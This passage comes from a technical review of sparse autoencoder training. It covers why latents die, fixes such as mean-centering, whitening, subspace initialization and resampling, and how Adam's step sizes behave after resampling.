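The shared bias learns the mean much more slowly than the live latents do. As the opening section shows, the gradient on a latent's encoder weights includes a factor of x − b_d, while the gradient on its encoder bias doesn't. When the inputs are large, a small change in the weights also has a large effect, so the live latents learn to reconstruct the mean long before the shared bias does. Changing the optimizer does not remove the weights' advantage. Even when every parameter moved by the same amount at each step, the weights captured the mean within a few thousand steps, while a bias that had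 to cover a distance of 200 barely moved in a million.

Once live latents reconstruct the mean, the remaining error no longer consistently pushes the bias toward the mean. With all the weights frozen, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, whereas in normal training it reached 87% after a million steps.

Recovery time therefore depends on the absolute length of the mean, which γ does not measure. The two layers with a γ of about 15 illustrate this. The mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in layer 9 of ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. (This 98% and the 72% quoted earlier for AlphaFold3 come from different experiments and should not be compared with each other.)

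### What AuxK does at high γ

AuxK is an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. It reduces the number of dead latents on some models, but Simon and colleagues could not get the dead fraction below 75% with it on the worst ones. This is because AuxK applies ReLU to the dead latents before using them, so a latent with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient from it. The bias also followed almost the same path with and without AuxK at every γ tested.

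AuxK prevents new deaths during training. Latents that point along the mean start with very large activations, because their decoder directions have length one and the mean is long. Once they reconstruct the mean, their activations fall. The level needed to enter the top k falls too, which lets other latents in, but the same decline pushes some latents below zero. At γ = 20, there was one new death by ReLU for every two latents that stopped being dead by TopK. At γ = 30, the numbers were about equal, so the total number of dead latents hardly changed even though many had switched from one group to the other. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, death by TopK fell by 79 percentage points during this phase while death by ReLU rose by 76.

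AuxK gives a gradient to latents that have positive pre-activations but don't reach the top k, which helps keep those pre-activations above zero. It prevented nearly all of the new deaths up to a γ of about 20 but almost none at 30. At 30, most latents that are dead by ReLU have been dead since initialization, and AuxK can't revive them.

The benefit of AuxK at high γ seems to depend on the training settings. In one synthetic experiment at γ = 40, AuxK brought the dead fraction close to zero after about 800,000 steps. In another at the same γ, with 8,192 latents, it left more than 84% dead at every learning rate except the highest. Even where AuxK worked, it took hundreds of thousands of steps to correct an offset that was measurable before training.

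### What mean-centering achieves

Mean-centering removes the shift from the start. This can be done by subtracting μ from the data or, equivalently at the first step, by starting b_d at μ, which adds no computation during training. Without an auxiliary loss, centering lowered the initial dead fraction from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. The benefit lasted through training. At layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of an ordinary run and about 25% with AuxK, while the centered autoencoder's dead fraction stayed near zero.

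To test whether the extra live latents were useful, Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from SwissProt, a database of annotated proteins. They counted a concept as recovered if at least one latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7.

| Latents | Concepts, uncentered | Concepts, centered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centered autoencoder with 2,048 latents recovered more concepts than an uncentered one four times as large. Quadrupling the uncentered dictionary added only 12 concepts, which is consistent with most of the new latents being dead. The comparison covers one layer of one model. On synthetic data, where the true directions are known, centering raised the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest match in the dictionary from 0.38 to 0.97.

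Simon and colleagues also tried rescaling every ESM3 activation vector to a common length. The fraction of dead features fell to about 20%, but the autoencoder recovered fewer concepts than the uncentered one.

Sparse autoencoders often work on language model activations without centering. In April 2024, Anthropic described a setup in which both biases start at zero and the encoder subtracts nothing from its input. Fewer than 1% of latents were still dead at the end of training on its language models. Simon and colleagues similarly found that centering changed little for GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low.

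A later setup that Anthropic published in January 2025 handles the shift differently, by using a sample of data to set each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires at a target rate. The rate is 10,000 divided by the number of latents, or 1% of inputs for a dictionary of a million latents. The latent with a shift of −10 in the earlier example would get an encoder bias of about 7.7 and fire whenever its signal exceeded 2.3. The researchers think this step is important for avoiding dead latents, though they did not test each of their choices separately. b_d still starts at zero, so the autoencoder has to learn the mean to reconstruct it.

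### Which mean to subtract

Removing the offset requires subtracting each dimension's average over many tokens. "Subtracting the mean" can also refer to subtracting the average over the dimensions of each activation vector, which leaves the problem in place. Gao and colleagues do this and then scale the vector to length one. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, this average is about 1, so the outlier dimension goes from 1,000 to 999 and still dominates after scaling.

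Subtracting the mean over tokens can also fail, because a few tokens with extreme norms can pull the mean far from the typical activation. Simon and colleagues instead subtract the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, which stays close to the typical activation as long as fewer than half of the tokens are extreme. The mean and the geometric median nearly agreed on 15 of the 19 models they compared. At layer 3 of the vision model DINOv3-B, however, 58% of latents were dead at the start of training without centering, 92% after subtracting the mean and none after subtracting the geometric median. They computed the median from only 500 tokens, so there is little reason not to use it.

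### When centering is not enough

On Evo1, centering lowered the initial dead fraction only from 96% to 73%, and 58% of latents were still dead after training. This happens because Evo1's activations vary almost entirely along a few directions, with 4 of the 4,096 principal components accounting for 99% of the variance. A latent that happens to align with these directions has a pre-activation that varies widely, so it reaches the top k, while most other latents never do.

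Effective rank measures how concentrated the variance is. If λᵢ is the variance along principal component i and pᵢ is its share of the total, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank equals 10 if the variance is spread evenly over 10 components, and 1 if all of it lies along one. Simon and colleagues suggest expecting trouble when it is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. In their table of the worst layer of each model, eight layers fall below 2%. After centering, five of these had 21–73% of latents dead, but the other three had less than 3%, so the rule produces false alarms. No layer above 2% had more than 1% dead.

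*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) calculates effective rank from singular values, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the components, so the 2% limit doesn't apply to its figures. If two components have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the paper's formula gives an effective rank of 1.36 and the variance-based formula gives 1.06.

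### Whitening

PCA whitening rotates centered activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so every direction has a variance of 1. Simon and colleagues found that this brought the initial dead fraction to zero on every model they tested. Rescaling the original dimensions to equal variance is not enough, because it leaves them correlated. On Evo1, this rescaling lowered the dead fraction only from 73% to 49%. Full whitening may be unnecessary, since raising each variance to the power of about 0.4 was enough to bring the dead fraction to zero on Evo1.

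If training measures the reconstruction error on the whitened activations, a direction that contains mostly noise can count as much as one with a thousand times its variance. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) avoids this problem by converting the output back to the original scale before computing the error, although its sparsity penalty still applies to the whitened representation.

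In experiments on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, whitening the activations lowered explained variance by about 5% in both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. The accuracy of predicting a label from a single latent rose by about 7%, from 0.754 to 0.809 for TopK. Scores on two tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts improved for ReLU but did not change significantly for TopK. A drop in explained variance is therefore not, by itself, a reason to abandon whitening. These experiments used language models and measured the quality of latents, so they do not show how whitening affects a dictionary trained on a model like Evo1.

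### Active Subspace Initialization

Active Subspace Initialization changes the autoencoder's starting weights without changing the data. Wang and colleagues developed it for the outputs of attention blocks. By their measure, these outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Among public autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents.

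A random direction in the full space has part of its length in dimensions where the activations hardly vary. The method removes that part. It finds the top principal directions of the centered activations, collects them as the columns of a matrix V, and projects the randomly initialized decoder directions onto them:

$$W_D \leftarrow W_D V V^{\top}, \qquad W_E = W_D^{\top}.$$

Here each row of W_D is one decoder direction, and W_E holds the matching encoder weights. Only the initialization changes, so training can still move latents out of the subspace.

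Wang and colleagues tested the method with a million latents on the attention output of Llama-3.1-8B. The fraction of dead latents fell from 87% to below 1%, but only when they also switched to SparseAdam, an optimizer that skips parameters with zero gradient. Without SparseAdam, the method left more latents dead than AuxK at the largest sizes, though it reconstructed better. The gains were marginal on activations without a clear low-rank structure. Wang and colleagues do not establish whether low rank itself causes latents to die.

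The method does not help much in the extreme cases. By default it keeps 768 directions, while the affected layers that Simon and colleagues studied had effective ranks between 3 and 31. The subspace therefore still contains the one or two directions that dominate. On Evo1, the dead fraction was low only when the subspace had one or two directions, which means every latent starts on the same line or in the same plane.

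### Deaths that begin during training

Checking the activations cannot rule out dead latents caused by the training settings. Simon and colleagues trained centered ReLU autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The autoencoders started with no dead latents, but with an L1 coefficient of 0.1, about 80% died during training.

A learning rate that is too high can also make latents overshoot early in training and stop activating. The evidence on how well centering protects against this is contradictory. Simon and colleagues write that the learning rate alone can push the fraction of dead latents above 90% with or without preprocessing, but in their results for the same synthetic experiment, centered autoencoders stay below 6% across the whole range of learning rates.

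After centering, a JumpReLU autoencoder can have a low dead fraction and still fail to be sparse. On Evo1 and AlphaFold3, centering reduced the dead fraction to zero, but L0 rose above 640 when the target was 64.

### The checks in order

1. Collect at least 100,000 activations from the exact model and layer, shuffled across documents. In the experiments by Simon and colleagues, the dead fraction stopped changing at about this sample size.
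2. Apply LayerNorm to a copy of the sample, then compute γ and the excess kurtosis. Use the two formulas with the planned k and dictionary size to estimate how many latents would start dead.
3. Compute the geometric median of the original activations and start b_d there. This is worth doing even at low γ, because it costs almost nothing.
4. Center the normalized copy and compute its effective rank from the variances. A value below 2% of the dimension is a warning.
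5. Build the autoencoder at its full planned size and run it, untrained, on 100,000 activations not used for centering. Count the latents that never fire. This test needs no assumption about tails or rank, so it should take precedence over the formulas if they disagree.
6. If fewer than 5% are dead, start training. If more are dead, try Active Subspace Initialization when the rank is only moderately low, or whitening when a few components dominate, and repeat the count.
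7. Record the final count next to the training log. If the dead fraction later climbs from near zero, look at the learning rate and the sparsity penalty before changing the preprocessing again.

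## Reviving dead latents by resampling

Preparing the activations does not help a latent that dies later in training. Dead latents get no gradient, so neuron resampling replaces their weights directly at set points in the run. Each dead latent's new weights point toward an input the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

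*Improving Autoencoder Training Performance for Hyperspectral Unmixing with Network Reinitialisation* (2021) describes a cruder form of resampling for autoencoders trained on images recorded at many wavelengths. One version of its method reinitializes an entire encoder layer when too many of the layer's activations are zero. That rule would not suit a sparse autoencoder, where about 99% of activations are zero by design and reinitializing the whole layer would discard live latents worth keeping.

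### The original procedure

Bricken and colleagues trained for a million steps on batches of 8,192 activation vectors. They resampled at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, each time as follows:

1. Find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the current loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Give each of these inputs a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
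4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length one, and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder weights in the same direction, with a length of 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder weights. Set its encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the values that the Adam optimizer has stored for every weight and bias that changed.

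The window of 12,500 steps covers 102 million activation vectors, so the test for death is very strict. A latent that fires on one token in 10 million would fire about ten times in that window and would not be resampled. The ultralow density cluster peaked at about this rate, so the procedure misses many useless latents. Resamplings are 25,000 steps apart, so a new latent has 12,500 steps to settle before the next count begins.

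All four resamplings fall in the first tenth of the run, and latents that die in the remaining 900,000 steps stay dead. Bricken and colleagues list training for too many steps as one cause of dead latents, along with small batches, a high learning rate and redundant data, such as too many tokens from the same context. Continuing to resample later in the run would take little extra compute, since step 2 needs only 100 extra batches and no gradients.

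Adam updates each parameter using running averages of its recent gradients and of their squares. After resampling, the averages for the replaced weights still come from the old weights' gradients, so step 6 resets them. Some training scripts also restart the learning rate from a low value after each resampling.

### Drawing the inputs

If three inputs have losses of 1, 2 and 3, the squared losses sum to 14, so the probabilities are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. The worst input is drawn 64% of the time, compared with 50% if probabilities were proportional to the loss itself. The preference for bad reconstructions is stronger than squaring the loss suggests, because the loss already contains a squared error. If one input's error vector is twice as long as another's, its squared error is 4 times as large and, ignoring the sparsity penalty, its probability is 16 times as large.

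A single extreme input can therefore take most of the draws. If one of the 819,200 inputs has 1,000 times the loss of each of the others, its squared loss is a million times theirs, and its probability is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000 + 819{,}199} \approx 55\%.$$

A token would have a loss of about this size if its activation vector were 32 times as long as those of the other tokens and its relative error were the same. If the draws are independent, more than half of the dead latents would then get identical weights. Identical latents receive identical gradients, so they can stay identical for the rest of the run. Drawing without replacement avoids this unless the sample contains many nearly identical extreme tokens. The randomness of the draws may also affect how well the dictionaries of two runs agree.

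### Why new latents start small

A resampled latent can fire on inputs that have little to do with the input used to initialize it. One such latent has little effect, but resampling may create thousands at once.

Suppose the live latents' encoder weights have an average length of one, b_d is zero, and the autoencoder already reconstructs an input of length 5 well. Suppose also that 500 new latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.05 with that input. With encoder weights of length one, each new latent fires with strength 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. Its decoder direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the input, so it adds 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 along the input. Together the 500 latents add 6.25, which increases the reconstruction along the input from 5 to 11.25.

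At one-fifth scale, the new latents add 1.25. The squared error along the input is then 1.6 instead of 39.1, because dividing the overshoot by 5 divides its square by 25. The L1 penalty from these latents also falls by a factor of five.

A cosine of 0.05 is typical for two random directions in 400 dimensions, so this input needs no special resemblance to the seeds. In general, let N be the number of resampled latents, n the dimension of the activations and s the length of the new encoder weights. If the new directions are random, about half of them have a positive cosine with a given input and fire. The average squared cosine is 1/n, which gives

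$$\frac{\text{overshoot}}{\text{length of the input}} \approx \frac{sN}{2n}.$$

The example corresponds to 1,000 resampled latents, half of which fire, in 400 dimensions. For 10,000 resampled latents in 2,048 dimensions, the ratio is 2.4 at full scale and still 0.49 at one-fifth scale. The squared overshoot grows with the square of N, so resampling a tenth of the dead latents at a time reduces it by a factor of 100 at each step.

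The small scale helps on the seed input too. Suppose the seed has length 5 and the live latents already reconstruct 3 of it, leaving an error of 2. At full scale, a new latent adds 5, which takes the total to 8 and increases the error to 3. At one-fifth scale, it adds 1 and reduces the error to 1.

Setting the encoder bias to zero removes the old bias, which may have killed the latent. If the old bias is −2 and the new weights give a match of 1 on the seed, keeping that bias leaves the latent dead after resampling. An old learned threshold can have the same effect. The drawback of a zero bias is that the latent can activate on weak matches, which a negative bias would prevent.

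The result is much worse when the activations have a large constant offset that b_d has not yet learned. Two inputs then share the mean and differ only in the rest, so their cosine is roughly γ²/(1 + γ²), where γ is outlier severity. At γ = 5, the cosine is 0.96, and 500 new latents at one-fifth scale in a ReLU autoencoder would add about 460 to the reconstruction of an input of length 5. Mean-centering should therefore come before resampling. When b_d is close to the mean, it also makes sense to subtract b_d from the seed, which the published steps do not mention. Otherwise the new weights point mostly along the mean, which the encoder has already removed from its input.

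Bricken and colleagues saw sudden loss spikes after resampling even at one-fifth scale. They do not explain why resampling too often made training diverge, but one plausible cause is that the live latents need time to adjust to the new ones. If the next resampling comes too soon, the inputs with the highest loss may be those whose reconstructions the previous resampling made worse. The procedure would then aim new latents at errors that would have gone away without them.

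### Later variants

Two recent papers initialize new latents from the residual, the part of an input that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) uses autoencoders to compare how different AI models represent the same data. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) studies dictionaries in which each decoder direction can use only a small, fixed subset of the activation's coordinates. Both use TopK autoencoders and set the new encoder bias to zero, as in the original resampling procedure.

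| | Bricken and colleagues | Bangachev and colleagues | Mendoza-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Four times in the first 10% of training | At regular intervals in the first 80% | Every 1,000 steps of a 5,000-step run |
| Dead means | No firing in 12,500 steps | No firing since the last resampling | Fewer than 5 firings in 256,000 inputs |
| Choice of input | Random, weighted by squared loss | Random, all equally likely | Largest residual in the current batch |
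| New direction | The input | The residual | The residual, on the allowed coordinates |
| Encoder length | 0.2 times the live average | 0.1 | 1 |
| Optimizer state | Reset | No reset listed | No reset listed |

An example with two perpendicular directions, e₁ and e₂, shows the advantage of seeding from the residual. If the dictionary contains only e₁, the input 4e₁ + 3e₂ leaves a residual of 3e₂. Seeding from the input gives the new latent the direction 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂, so it also fires on 4e₁ alone, which the dictionary already reconstructs perfectly. Seeding from the residual gives it the missing direction, e₂, so it does not fire on 4e₁.

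An L1 penalty can make the residual misleading. In the earlier shrinkage example with λ = 1, the residual is 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂, which points halfway between two directions already in the dictionary. TopK autoencoders trained without the penalty do not have this problem.

The variants also choose inputs differently. Bangachev and colleagues draw them uniformly, which keeps extreme inputs from dominating but makes a well-reconstructed input as likely to be chosen as a poorly reconstructed one. The residual of a well-reconstructed input is small and may be mostly noise, which the method then scales up to a full-length direction. Mendoza-Smith's rule, as written, gives every dead latent the same input, the one with the largest residual in a batch of 256. The new directions still differ in his design because each latent keeps different coordinates, but in an ordinary dictionary they would be identical.

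#### Encoder scale in a TopK autoencoder

Small encoder weights are riskier in a TopK autoencoder. Suppose the residual has length 2 and is perpendicular to the part the live latents reconstruct. A new latent with encoder weights of length 0.1 has a pre-activation of 0.2 on its own seed. If the k-th largest activation on that input is 0.5, the latent does not fire, gets no gradient and remains dead. With weights of length 1, the pre-activation is 2 and the latent fires.

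Full-length weights are also less dangerous under TopK, because at most k latents can fire on an input, however many are new. The case for scaling weights down comes from ReLU autoencoders, where any number of new latents can fire together. Checking how many new latents fire on the inputs that seeded them can help in choosing a scale for a TopK run.

#### Latents that are almost dead

Mendoza-Smith's test for dead latents catches those that fire occasionally, which the original test misses. But it also catches working latents that fire rarely. A latent that fires on a random 1 in 100,000 inputs would average 2.6 firings in the window and have an 88% chance of firing fewer than five times, which the test counts as dead. 1 in 100,000 was the typical firing rate of the interpretable group in the dictionary with two density peaks that Bricken and colleagues describe.

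The looser test may do less harm in Mendoza-Smith's main experiments because they use only 200,000 training tokens, so a concept that occurs about once per 100,000 tokens would appear only about twice. With billions of tokens, the same rule could repeatedly erase rare latents before they finish training.

Latents that are almost dead can also persist despite a method for reviving dead ones. *SynthSAEBench* reports that at an L0 of 15, dead latents increased in BatchTopK autoencoders even with an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. The increase was larger in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes. The latents counted as dead still fired occasionally, which the paper interprets as a sign that training had settled into poor local minima.

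#### Switching resampling off

Mendoza-Smith disables resampling when more than 80% of latents are dead. At that point, resampling would replace most of the dictionary at once, using residuals from the few latents that still work. The limit also excludes the runs with the most dead latents, such as the uncentered AlphaFold3 autoencoder that started with 98% of its latents dead. A dead fraction this high is a reason to stop the run and find the cause.

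Resampling cannot make up for a badly designed dictionary. Mendoza-Smith compared two dictionaries that used the same resampling rule. In one, each latent could use a random 200 of the 512 coordinates, and in the other, each latent was confined to one of two fixed blocks of coordinates. On held-out data, 0.7% of latents were dead with random subsets and 6.2% with fixed blocks.

### Dead latents as spurious minima

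Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a theoretical reason why resampling should help. They assume that activations are sums of true features, each with its own direction, and that two features almost never occur together. For an autoencoder without biases, the loss is then approximately a sum with one term per feature:

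$$\tilde{L} = \sum_d M_d\, \lVert w_d - W_D\, \sigma(W_E w_d) \rVert^2 .$$

Here w_d is the direction of feature d, W_E and W_D are the encoder and decoder weights, and σ is the rule that determines which latents fire. The weight M_d is larger for features that are strong or often appear alone.

As long as each feature keeps activating the same latents, this loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and vice versa. A partial minimum is a point where changing the encoder or the decoder alone cannot reduce the loss. It is spurious if a better solution exists.

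Their example has two equally weighted features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, only the stronger of which can fire. Latent 1 has encoder weights (1, 1), so it fires with strength 1 for both features. Latent 2 is dead. The best output for latent 1 is the average of the two features, (½, ½), which leaves a squared error of ½ on each. The total loss is therefore 1, while a dictionary with one latent per feature would have a loss of 0.

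All gradients are zero at this point. Latent 1 cannot improve the result, because no single direction can reconstruct two perpendicular features with a total loss below 1. Only latent 2 could reduce the loss, and it receives no gradient.

#### Where the general proof fails

Tang and colleagues claim that similar minima are common. According to their theorem, a partial minimum with positive loss exists for every achievable assignment in which each feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent is activated by several features. The theorem assumes at least as many latents as features, so whenever features share a latent, at least one other latent must be dead.

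The proof miscalculates the encoder's gradient by replacing each feature's direction, a vector, with a single number. This makes the gradient appear to be zero when it may not be.

The theorem fails in the two-feature example if the features have different weights. If the second feature has twice the weight of the first, the best decoder direction for latent 1 with encoder weights (1, 1) is (⅓, ⅔). The gradient on those encoder weights is (4/9, −4/9), so training makes the latent respond less to the first feature and more to the second. The encoder and decoder gradients can both be zero while latent 1 fires for both features only if the two features have equal weight.

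The conclusion about dead latents still holds. Latent 1 drifts toward representing only the second feature, leaving the first unreconstructed, and the loss again approaches 1. Latent 2 is still dead, and using it is still the only way to reduce the loss further.

The assumption that features are rare more seriously limits how well the theory applies to real runs. The paper bounds the error of its approximation by Cq², where C is the largest squared reconstruction error on any input and q is an upper limit on the average number of features per input. At q = 1, the bound already equals C, and autoencoders for language models typically use dozens of latents per input. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may weaken when this many latents are active. They also do not prove that gradient descent reaches a good solution.

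#### Resampling in the two-feature example

The original procedure does not always escape the minimum in this example. Suppose it draws the input (1, 0) for latent 2. Latent 1's encoder weights have length √2, so latent 2 gets encoder weights of length 0.28 and a pre-activation of 0.28 on that input. Latent 1 has a larger pre-activation of 1, so it is selected instead and latent 2 stays dead.

If both latents could fire, as in a ReLU autoencoder, the loss would immediately drop from 1 to 0.80 and latent 2 would start to receive gradients. When only one can fire, latent 2 needs larger weights. At the full length of √2, it fires on its seed instead of latent 1, and the loss drops to 0.67.

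### The experiment on Llama 3.1 8B

Tang and colleagues tested resampling by training autoencoders with 131,072 latents on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Training lasted 30,000 steps, with 4,096 activations per step. They compared ordinary training with a run that periodically resampled dead latents after step 5,000. The resampled run finished with a lower loss, and they conclude that resampling helped the optimizer escape spurious minima.

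The evidence is one training curve for each method. The paper gives no loss values, dead fractions or repeated seeds for this experiment, so readers cannot compare the size of the improvement with ordinary variation between runs. The runs were also short, using about 123 million activations, 1.5% of what Bricken and colleagues used, and the advantage may shrink or grow with more training.

Even a reliable improvement would not confirm the theory in detail. Dead latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so reviving them should lower the loss whether or not the run was at a partial minimum. The comparison also does not show that badly reconstructed inputs are a good basis for the new weights, because random weights might have worked as well.

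A better test would continue training from one checkpoint at step 5,000 in three ways: without resampling, with dead latents reinitialized from badly reconstructed inputs, and with dead latents reinitialized to random weights of the same length. Recording the dead fraction and held-out loss over several random seeds would separate the benefit of reviving latents from the benefit of choosing their directions. Bricken and colleagues report that their procedure did better than both no resampling and standard random reinitialization, but they give no figures and describe the support for their training choices as intuition and anecdotal evidence.

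## Learning rate and optimizer settings around resampling

After resampling gives a latent new weights, the optimizer determines how far they move over the next few hundred steps. Most researchers train sparse autoencoders with Adam. Under Adam's usual settings, these weights can move by several times the learning rate per step, and the latent may lose the direction that resampling gave it.

### How Adam sets the size of a step

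For each parameter θ, Adam's running averages of the gradient g and of its square, called moments, are

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 .$$

Both start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects this bias using the step number t, and then updates the parameter:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon} .$$

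Here α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the usual β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m covers roughly the last 10 gradients and v the last 1,000.

On the first step of training, m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g². Dividing them by 0.1 and 0.001 restores g and g², so the parameter moves by α. If the gradient stays constant, every later step is also α. If gradients change sign from batch to batch, they partly cancel in m but not in v, so the steps are smaller.

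### The first steps of a resampled latent

Common implementations of Adam keep one step counter for a whole weight tensor, such as the one holding every latent's encoder weights. Resampling replaces some rows of that tensor but doesn't reset the counter. By step 25,000, when Bricken and colleagues first resample, the bias correction has no noticeable effect.

The new latent's moments, however, are zero if the training script resets them. They are almost zero even if it doesn't, because v shrinks by a factor of about 270,000 over 12,500 steps without a gradient. (SparseAdam, which Wang and colleagues used, would preserve a silent latent's old moments, so the reset matters more there.)

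If the gradient is constant after resampling, then after k steps m is (1 − β₁ᵏ)g and v is (1 − β₂ᵏ)g². Without bias correction, the size of the step is

$$\frac{\text{step}}{\alpha} = \frac{1-\beta_1^k}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^k}} .$$

The first step is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times the learning rate. The steps peak at about 6.6 times the learning rate at step 12, because m approaches the gradient much sooner than v approaches the squared gradient. They are still 3.2 times the learning rate at step 100. Over those 100 steps, the parameter moves a total of 466 times the learning rate, compared with 100 times in the first 100 steps of training.

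A small encoder scale makes this worse, because Adam's steps do not shrink with the weights. Suppose a new latent's encoder vector has 512 weights and a norm of 0.2, so a typical weight is about 0.009. With a learning rate of 0.001, the first 12 steps can move each weight by 0.068, nearly eight times its starting size. Gradient clipping does little to prevent this, because a smaller gradient reduces m and √v in the same proportion.

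These figures are calculated for the worst case, not measured on an autoencoder. Real gradients vary, which makes the steps smaller. But a new latent with a zero bias can fire on many inputs and may receive a gradient in nearly every batch, so its early gradients could be fairly consistent.

The best experimental evidence comes from a related problem. In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models in which only some weights are active. At regular intervals, they removed some active weights and activated others. They derive the same factor of 3.16 for the first step of a newly activated weight.

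In a model with 240 million parameters, the loss spiked after these changes. Activating more weights at once made the spikes larger, while removing weights without activating new ones caused none. Preserving the Adam moments of the new weights greatly reduced or eliminated the spikes. These results support the mechanism, but the experiments did not include autoencoders.

Xiao and colleagues fix the problem by giving each new weight its own step counter, so that bias correction works again. They also raise each new weight's learning rate gradually from zero.

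Restarting the counter for the whole tensor would be simpler. New latents would then take steps of size α under a constant gradient. The live latents' moments need no correction, so correcting them would temporarily shrink their steps, to 15% of normal at the lowest point. The smaller steps might even help while the dictionary adjusts, but this reasoning is based on arithmetic, not on a tested recipe.

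Adam can cause a loss spike after resampling, but so can many new latents firing together and overshooting the input, as the previous section explained. The overshoot is present before the optimizer takes a step, whereas Adam's updates are largest about a dozen steps later. Logging the loss at every step for the first 100 steps after resampling can help tell the two causes apart.

### Dropping the learning rate and raising it again

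Arthur Conmy tried a simpler remedy in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (2023). He cut the learning rate to a tenth of its normal value immediately after each resampling, then raised it back along a cosine curve over 1,000 steps. He used the same warmup at the start of training.

The table gives the step sizes from the constant-gradient calculation with this restart applied, as multiples of the normal learning rate. It includes β₁ = 0, which some labs use.

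| Steps since resampling | β₁ = 0.9 | β₁ = 0.9, restart | β₁ = 0 | β₁ = 0, restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 31.6 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 0.66 | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With β₁ = 0.9, the restart keeps every step below about 1.3 times the normal learning rate. It also slows the live latents, which lose the equivalent of about 450 normal steps per resampling. That loss is small in a run of several hundred thousand steps.

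Conmy tested the restart as one of five choices in training autoencoders on a one-layer language model. He ranked them in this order of importance:

1. *Width.* Wide autoencoders were crucial for recovering more of the loss at a low L0. Conmy wants loss recovered above 90%. He puts the narrow autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues mainly analyzed at about 79%.
2. *Resampling.* Loss recovered rose sharply at the resampling points in almost all runs. L0 jumped too, but soon fell back to slightly above its earlier value.
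3. *Dropping and rewarming the learning rate.* This improved loss recovered in autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, though by less than resampling did. Conmy also tested it with about 65,000 latents.
4. *Learning rate.* Lower rates killed latents less quickly but seemed to lead to a higher L0 without better loss recovered. He settled on 0.0012.
5. *Shuffling the activations.* Three runs without a shuffled buffer did better than runs that used all his other preferred settings. He found this surprising and did not recommend giving up shuffling.

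He also compared resampling from badly reconstructed inputs with ordinary reinitialization in several of the wider autoencoders. Ordinary reinitialization slightly lowered L0 but greatly reduced the loss recovered. This is some evidence that the choice of new weights matters beyond reviving dead latents. The two methods may also have given the new weights different lengths, so their direction might not explain the whole gap.

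Conmy presents the ranking as a best guess from quick experiments. He is particularly unsure about the learning-rate result because he stopped many runs early. Most runs used only 245 million tokens, about 3% of the data that Bricken and colleagues used. He judged the runs by L0 and loss recovered, not by whether people could interpret the latents.

The test of the restart is also confounded, because the runs without a restart also had no warmup at the start of training. The initial warmup could therefore explain the improvement. A cleaner comparison would use the same initial warmup in every run and vary only what happens after resampling.

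Small differences in L0 also warrant caution, because Anthropic found that training twice as long with half as many latents could lower L0 by 30% while changing the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%.

Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the restart in later experiments with gated autoencoders. They found that resampling generally stopped helping after just over a billion tokens. They also found shuffling important on Pythia-2.8B, where they used sequences of 2,048 tokens instead of 128.

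Their results for standard autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma-7B complicate the advice to lower the learning rate. Seven pairs of runs match in layer, width and sparsity coefficient but use different learning rates, 0.001 and 0.00075. The lower rate left more latents alive in five pairs and fewer in two. At layer 20, 36% of latents were alive at the lower rate and 3% at the higher one. In one pair at layer 13, 26% were alive at the lower rate and 65% at the higher one. The researchers called the death of latents unpredictable.

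### Warming up the sparsity penalty

Many setups raise the sparsity coefficient λ gradually from zero so that the penalty does not deactivate latents before they learn a useful direction.

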